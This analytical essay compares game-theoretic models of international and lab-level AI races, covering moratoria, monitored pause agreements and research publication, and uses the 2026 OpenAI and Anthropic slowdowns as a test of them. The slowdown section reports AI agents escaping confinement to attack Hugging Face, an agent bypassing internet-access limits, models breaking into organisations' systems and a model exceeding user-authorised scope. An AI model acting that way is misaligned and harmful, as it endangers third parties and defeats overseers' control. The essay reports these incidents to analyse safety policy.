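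In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study how such uncertainty affects safety. In their model, states race to use a dangerous military technology. More safety means worse performance, and a disaster affects every state. Like Armstrong and colleagues, they compare races in which states know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's.

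Revealing capabilities leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart. If they learn they are close, they cut safety drastically, as a leader with a small lead did in Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on balance, a race is less dangerous when states' strengths are public than when each state knows only its own. The exception is a very decisive race, in which a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly tend to think the AI race is decisive, so they have the most reason to worry about states revealing their strength.

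### Can self-interest produce a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that states can want a moratorium on superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. In its model, two states choose once, simultaneously, whether to race or pause. A winner that raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a winner that paused never does. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and $1-W$ to its rival, and a catastrophe is worth $-C$ to both.

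The chance of winning depends on the capability gap and on a number $\sigma$, which measures how much luck matters. Let $q$ be the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. A state does best to pause alongside a rival that pauses if

$$C \ge \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-0.15/\sigma}\right)q - 1,$$

and to pause even while its rival races if

$$C \ge \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{0.15/\sigma}-1\right)q - 1.$$

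With a winner-takes-all prize ($W = 1$) and $\sigma$ at 0.1, these conditions give:

| | Level states | One state 0.1 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both pausing is an equilibrium if $C$ is at least | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Both racing is no longer an equilibrium if $C$ is above | 8.9 | 4.3 |

When two states are level in the race, a catastrophe has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good before a mutual pause can hold. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. If one state leads, a pause is harder to start, because the laggard gives up its best chance of winning by pausing. But if $C$ is high enough, a lead makes the pause more secure, because the leader will slow down first and the laggard then prefers to follow.

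A $C$ above 1 is Armstrong and colleagues' assumption on a different scale, although the paper presents it as a departure. Setting a safe victory to 1 and a catastrophe to 0 turns the paper's payoffs into theirs, with an enmity of $W/(1+C)$. The thresholds for level states then become enmities of about 0.39 and 0.10. Stafford and colleagues' model also has a voluntary moratorium at low enmity. With the parameters of the earlier safety table, two states at knowledge level 2 can both wait for the safe version if their enmity is at most 0.2 and the most powerful version carries a risk of at least about 10%.

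The models therefore disagree less about self-interest than their titles suggest. They differ more over what a state can do when it is behind. In the moratorium model, every racing state runs the same 15% risk, so a state that is behind can't take more risk than the leader. The model also assumes that pausing brings perfect safety immediately, whereas states in Stafford and colleagues' model have to wait for safety knowledge while their rival may catch up. Even with a pause, one of the two states in the moratorium model still wins the race to superintelligence, so the model describes a slower, safer race rather than a ban.

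Somebody always wins in the formula, so $\sigma$ represents the role of luck rather than doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. This also affects the paper's claim that such doubt favours a pause. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 does lower the first threshold for level states from 1.6 to 0.8, but that result is closer to Emery-Xu and colleagues' finding that less decisive races are safer.

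The paper's evidence that governments are becoming more worried is mainly open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and new safety institutes. These show growing concern, but they don't show that any government values $C$ at 1.6 or more.

### An agreement with a time limit

The moratorium model also leaves out secret cheating, which is the main subject of *Agreements Have a Clock*. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 for racing undetected and 0.6 for pausing while the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the pause needs monitoring.

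If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country resumes its programme and the cheat's payoff is 1.0. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32%. To be timely, detection must come before the cheat overtakes its rival. If inspectors uncover cheating at a rate of $m$ a month and have $w$ months before that happens, the chance of timely detection is $1-e^{-mw}$, so $m$ must be at least $0.383/w$.

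Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff by 27 per unit of $m$. Each gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will accept an $m$ above 0.056. The agreement can therefore work only while the window is at least 6.9 months.

The longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower that cheats would need to catch up, because both countries keep installing chips even though neither's AI improves. It would need 12 months if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 after a year of compliance, and 5.7 after two years. In this example the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. If both countries also carry out the same verified safety research, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

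The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040. That is 60 months, far longer than any of these limits, so it would need cheaper monitoring, restrictions on new chips or some other safeguard. The limits are even shorter for more evenly matched rivals. If they have the same capability and compute, and a six-month lead would be decisive, no agreement can start at the assumed monitoring cost.

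A greater danger doesn't necessarily make the agreement stronger. The payoffs above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If the chance is 80%, as in Gan's takeoff scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume isn't credible and monitoring can't deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4.

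The payoffs and costs are invented, so none of these dates is a forecast. It is also unclear what counts as a successful breakout. In Gan's simulation, a follower that overtakes a paused leader still finishes second, because once ahead it has nobody to copy. It gains from cheating only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

### Publishing every finding

A foreign rival can reverse the domestic conclusion about openness. In Gan's racing model, labs that published everything immediately had no lead to gain over each other, so they slowed down as much as they did under a common rule. But foreign labs could read the same papers, which corresponds to a higher diffusion rate in the follower model.

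If a follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a stopped leader, the formula above implies that doubling diffusion cuts the catch-up time to about eight months, and multiplying diffusion by ten cuts it to less than three. If the leader kept the same speed for long enough after diffusion doubled and before stopping, the gap would also halve, and the follower would need only six months.

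The follower doesn't have to publish, so it can use the shared findings and keep its own secret. The open labs put only 0.06% of their compute into research. In Gan's calibration, the follower's own research at the same capability is as fast as theirs would be if they put in 0.86%. Since quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, the follower moves almost four times as fast. Publication then ends the domestic contest by giving a foreign lab the lead.

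Even if publication had no effect abroad, slowing domestic research to 0.85% would lower the global risk only from 80% to 72%, so a modest increase in risk from foreign labs could outweigh the benefit. Publication could still reduce the danger if foreign labs were already obtaining most of the findings through theft, recruitment or imitation, because it would then change little abroad while still ending the contest at home. It would also do less harm if foreign labs had the findings but lacked the chips to use them, a limit that Gan's diffusion term does not include.

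The foreign labs might instead give something in return. If they publish too, nobody can build a private lead. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a different exchange, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology. Each side can have a reason to keep such a pact without outside enforcement. But when technological supremacy is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

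Publication might even help when a hostile laggard is already taking risks with safety, since catching up would let it use safer methods. But Stafford and colleagues warn that openness can also make a laggard that would have given up capable enough to compete by taking risks. To judge whether publication would help, one therefore has to know whether the rival could win with what it already has, as well as whether it is hostile.

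The AI Futures Project's narrower proposal, to publish only safety research, avoids much of this problem. Gan puts the global risk at 90% if the leading country limits capability research to 7.7% of compute and gives 25% to safety while the follower races to the finish. The risk falls to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. But Gan assumes that the follower races at the same speed however safe its systems become. A follower that was holding back out of fear might use the safety findings to deploy sooner, as in the table where a safer technology led to a riskier race. Publishing safety research is therefore most clearly useful when the foreign lab is already going as fast as it can.

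### Models that include everything

All of these models leave out something that matters, such as elections, public anger, electricity or lobbying. System dynamics tries to include such things by representing the world as stocks, flows and feedback loops. In 2026, a research team used it to model a pause in AI development. In the model, AI capabilities speed up further progress and cause harm. The harm provokes public anger, which leads to domestic and international regulation, while companies lobby against that regulation.

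The team warns that modelling such a large subject means stacking uncertain claims, "making the end result somewhat arbitrary". When the simulation gives an implausible result, they reconsider the logic that produced it. This is a sensible way to find gaps in their thinking, but the result can't then count as evidence for the model, because the team's sense of what was plausible helped to produce it. They also haven't yet tested how much the results change when the inputs do.

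A small part of the project contains a sharper claim about a process that feeds on itself and a limit that tightens in response. In the simplest equations that fit the team's description, capability $x$ grows at the rate $a(x-l)$ and the limit $l$ grows at the rate $c(x-l)$, so the gap between them changes at the rate $(a-c)(x-l)$. If regulation responds faster than capability accelerates ($c > a$), the gap closes and growth stops. If it responds more slowly, growth is exponential, however strict the rules eventually become. Researchers could compare $a$ and $c$ with real data, which would be much harder to do for the full model.

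Clancy and Naugle's model of AI sovereignty covers resources with similar breadth. Besides the levels of cabinets, data centres and nations, it includes delays between noticing a shortage and fixing it. A country with plenty of chips may still stall because it lacks power or cooling water. The model also lets each country damage the other's supplies, which the game models above do not allow. Clancy and Naugle cite Iran's drone attack on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

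Their diagram has no equations yet, and its growth curves are hypotheses rather than derived results. It can suggest that a cap on domestic chips would matter less if electricity were the real bottleneck, but it can't quantify the difference. Stafford and colleagues' model is much narrower, but it makes a definite, falsifiable prediction about when a laggard gambles.

### Washington and Beijing

The formal models mostly assume that the second country wants to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China does, since it does not yet appear to them to be set on racing to superintelligence. In 2024, by contrast, a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and in September 2026 Donald Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

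If Rendall and colleagues are right, the risks in the first table exaggerate what the United States would lose by slowing down, because they are based on a follower that never stops racing. An American sprint could also push another country into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. But their reading may be wrong or stop being true, and a government can't easily check another's intentions.

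The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. In its statement on 26 September, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence", while China said it valued Washington's use of the term.

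A channel for incidents falls far short of the monitoring in Gan's agreement, which has to reveal a secret programme within months. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, suggests an intermediate step in which the two countries would tell each other where their major data centres are and how their unreleased systems are progressing. Sharing this information could help them prepare for inspections and judge when restraint had become urgent. Emery-Xu and colleagues' reasoning implies that it should also make the race safer, unless both sides think a small lead would decide the race.

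## The slowdowns of 2026 as a test of the models

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had slowed some of its work for safety reasons. Both had strong rivals, and no common rule required them to slow down. The models of the race differ on why a lab in that position might slow down, so the episode is a rough test of them.

The slowdowns affected two stages of training. In pretraining, the first, longest and most expensive stage, a model learns from a huge body of data. In reinforcement learning, it then practises tasks by trial and error, and some of those tasks involve running code or using the internet. A lab can stop either stage while its researchers keep developing new methods.

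### OpenAI's pauses and shelved release

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their confined environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. OpenAI then stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet. It later let the models run code again under tighter restrictions and reviewed each job before letting it restart, as Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

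On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, and it paused any Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to check the new safeguards. OpenAI cited the July attack and the evidence about Astra as its reasons. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

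The two-week pause was already over when OpenAI announced it. A Chinese financial news service, 财联社, in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), noted that this was OpenAI's second such announcement that month and described such announcements as the latest fashionable way for American labs to show off their models. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. But OpenAI kept the tighter controls, and it estimates that its monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

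The second pause followed another failure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's limits on internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India) takes this sequence from OpenAI's own report. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would restart when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but set no date. The pause did not cover its less capable models.

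On 28 September, OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what its users had authorised it to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed.

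### Anthropic's delays

On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It kept releasing models during the autumn, including updates to its most advanced ones, as Scripps News notes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

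On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require better security and alignment than it had at the time. He said that no safety or security incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

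Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Customers can still use its current models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and smaller-scale research continues. Amodei acknowledges that this research will make up for some of the lost time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

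Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. It has also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people is about 2% of Anthropic's staff, but they include senior technical leaders, so the effect on research may be disproportionately large.

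The delay to dangerous capabilities is probably much shorter than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate a median delay of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so a run that starts in January can use what they have learned since November.

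### What the rivals did

Other labs kept releasing models. In August, during OpenAI's first slowdown, xAI released Grok 4.6 (9to5Mac), and the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a test version of its V4 Flash model (Bloomberg). Xiaomi, another Chinese company, released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September (TechNode).

Google disclosed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test in May. It then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article whose sources include a comment that Google was not slowing down. In early August, Meta had also disclosed an intrusion by one of its models. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied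 that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

We can learn little from these releases about how the rivals responded. A model released in October has usually been in training for months, so Google was probably committed to its autumn releases before OpenAI's September pause. None of the releases listed here can have been a response to Anthropic's delay, because they all came before 30 November. A rival that sped up would more likely have moved computing power into research, which outsiders might not notice until its next model appeared.

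### Two essays, a statement and an accord

Amodei first argued for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). The July attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

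Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the access that an employee has. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, as the Indian news agency ANI reported.

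On 29 September, Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it isn't a common rule in the models' sense.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei turned to legislation. He wants the law to require more than Anthropic or the Accord's signatories have agreed to do voluntarily:

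| Subject | Voluntary so far | Proposed for US law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Anthropic publishes its own risk reports | Required before every frontier training run and internal deployment |
| Testing | Outside auditors under the Accord | Mandatory tests by the government or licensed bodies, with power to block a model |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them | Required at every frontier lab |
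| Wait before a new model helps to improve the next | 14 days at Anthropic, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Pace | Anthropic's pretraining delay of six weeks or more | No training or deployment past set capability levels without matching safety progress |

Amodei still rejects a complete stop, because he thinks it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Over six more generations of models, the number he optimistically assumes, the waits would total only 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because labs could keep using the previous model for research during each wait. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic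 applied its 14-day wait throughout the takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limits, which would evolve, on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would also have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time they passed a capability threshold. Altman and Brockman suggest setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, alongside other tests. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI will publish its perplexity results over time, although they are commercially sensitive.

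Publishing these results may affect the race more than the broader principles do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing becomes harder to sustain when a lab can build a lead before its rivals notice. Regular figures for unreleased models would reduce that problem if OpenAI reports them promptly and others can check them. OpenAI also has trouble seeing what its rivals do, and complains that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether they follow comparable standards.

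### The cartel objection

Competitors who agree to limit output normally form a cartel, and labs that agreed to slow down could face the same accusation. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. He suggests limited antitrust exemptions for cooperation on safety, as NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains.

Other critics worry less about a private agreement than about the proposed law. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that established labs can afford the lawyers that regulation requires and could write the rules to keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker also reports his objection that Amodei doesn't say who would control the regulators. The Hot Air opinion piece *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that the proposed evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

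Amodei's proposals partly address this. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company seeking only protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with Amodei on both, though he is otherwise critical of Anthropic's strategy. The waiting period would also constrain the leading lab most, because it applies to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. OpenAI says it supports a competitive ecosystem instead of a race with a single winner.

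Mandatory testing and embedded evaluators are different, because much of their cost would be the same for a small lab as for a large one. The concern about evaluators' independence is also reasonable, but Hot Air exaggerates in treating the whole AI safety field as Amodei's creation. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety has declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab.

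Even if Anthropic would benefit from such a law, it might be asking for one sincerely, since in the models a common rule can leave every lab better off. An ordinary cartel also benefits its members, but at its customers' expense. Slower AI progress would hurt customers too, because products would arrive later. The case for accepting that delay depends on the danger to everyone else, so critics who think the danger is small have good reason to oppose the rule even if Amodei is completely sincere.

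### Three explanations for the slowdowns

Each level offers a plausible account of why the labs slowed down, and the accounts lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | When labs slow down | What rivals do | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' judgement (lab level) | When a leader comes to see more danger, with or without an incident | Vary with their own leaders | Until the leader is satisfied, even if rivals gain |
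| Security failures, liability and investors (organisational level) | Soon after a lab's own failure, or when the cost of delay falls | Carry on unless they have similar problems | As long as the repairs take or investors allow |
| Shared incidents and expected regulation (systemic level) | At about the same time, including labs with no recent failure | Slow down too, or put pressure on the first lab to stop waiting | Until a rule arrives or the pressure passes |

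OpenAI's pauses fit the organisational account well. The first came a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the second began within days of another failure. In both cases, OpenAI restricted the kinds of work that had gone wrong and made restarting it conditional on repairs.

Liability probably explains less of this. According to Amodei, the July attack injured nobody and did little economic damage, so any compensation should have been small. However, OpenAI may have feared what the next incident would cost.

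Leaders' judgement could explain the same decisions. Altman said that OpenAI had always intended to act if capabilities outran safety. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns to become common until the labs had shared safety standards. The August pause also had two stated causes, the attack and the warning about Astra, and either might have been enough. If so, neither would count as the cause under the but-for test, as in the earlier case of two labs that would each have built a dangerous system.

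Anthropic's November delay is the strongest evidence for the lab-level account, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. But in September he argued that every frontier lab should act as if the July attack had happened to it. If Anthropic was following that advice, that incident at a rival helped cause the delay, and the delay also fits the systemic account.

Anthropic also faced public and political pressure at home. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were building. A company that expected regulation might slow down early to influence the law or to practise complying with it. Anthropic's 14-day wait, a short version of a rule it wants Congress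 to adopt, would make sense for either purpose, but it would make equal sense if the company's leader simply thought the rule was right.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, contrary to what the simplest organisational account predicts. The company, which had been listed for 11 days, was worth about $1.3 trillion, so the rise added roughly $90 billion to its value. Shareholders may have thought that the delay would cost little or that regulation would hurt rivals more. Or the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, since one morning's price also reflects the rest of the market and other news.

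By Waltz's reasoning, the pressure to race can't explain when the slowdowns began, because the main rivals and the size of the prize were much the same in August as in the spring. But the labs' information about the danger had changed. In both Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's, labs that come to believe the danger is greater have more reason to slow down, even if the competition stays the same.

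However, that information reached every lab, and they responded differently. Google continued to release models, Meta delayed one, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training. This is weak evidence that the people and organisations involved mattered. Amodei describes the incidents at other labs as less severe than OpenAI's, so the labs weren't responding to identical problems. To separate the three accounts, one would also want to compare labs that had the same failure but different leaders, or the same leaders but no rivals, and four or five companies in one autumn don't provide those comparisons.

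The rivals' responses are also mixed. OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, which supports what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which labs copy each other's good practices. This doesn't show that rivals would also copy a slowdown, since a lab gives up far less of its lead by accepting evaluators. Mowshowitz makes the related objection that a lab that stays at the frontier to set an example may lead its rivals to copy its safety practices, but also encourages them to go faster.

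This evidence comes mainly from the companies themselves. They chose which work to describe as paused, and outsiders can't easily check how fast it would otherwise have gone. Even a company's organisation can be disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders in each risk area now reported to its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

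The length of the slowdowns is weak evidence for which account is right, because the known delays were too short and partial for the labs to risk much. OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Gan's model, if one of three evenly matched labs finished six weeks late, its chance of winning the prize would fall only from 33% to 31%, and the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 74%. If Lifland is right that the real delay is a few days, both changes would be much smaller. Under all three accounts, a lab could accept a delay that small, whether because its leaders are cautious, its investors are watching the share price or it expects a new law.

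January may provide a better test. If Anthropic's safeguards are still not good enough and it extends the delay even as Google and OpenAI pull ahead, that would be stronger evidence for the importance of its leaders' judgement than the first six weeks have been. If pretraining starts on schedule, all three explanations will remain possible.
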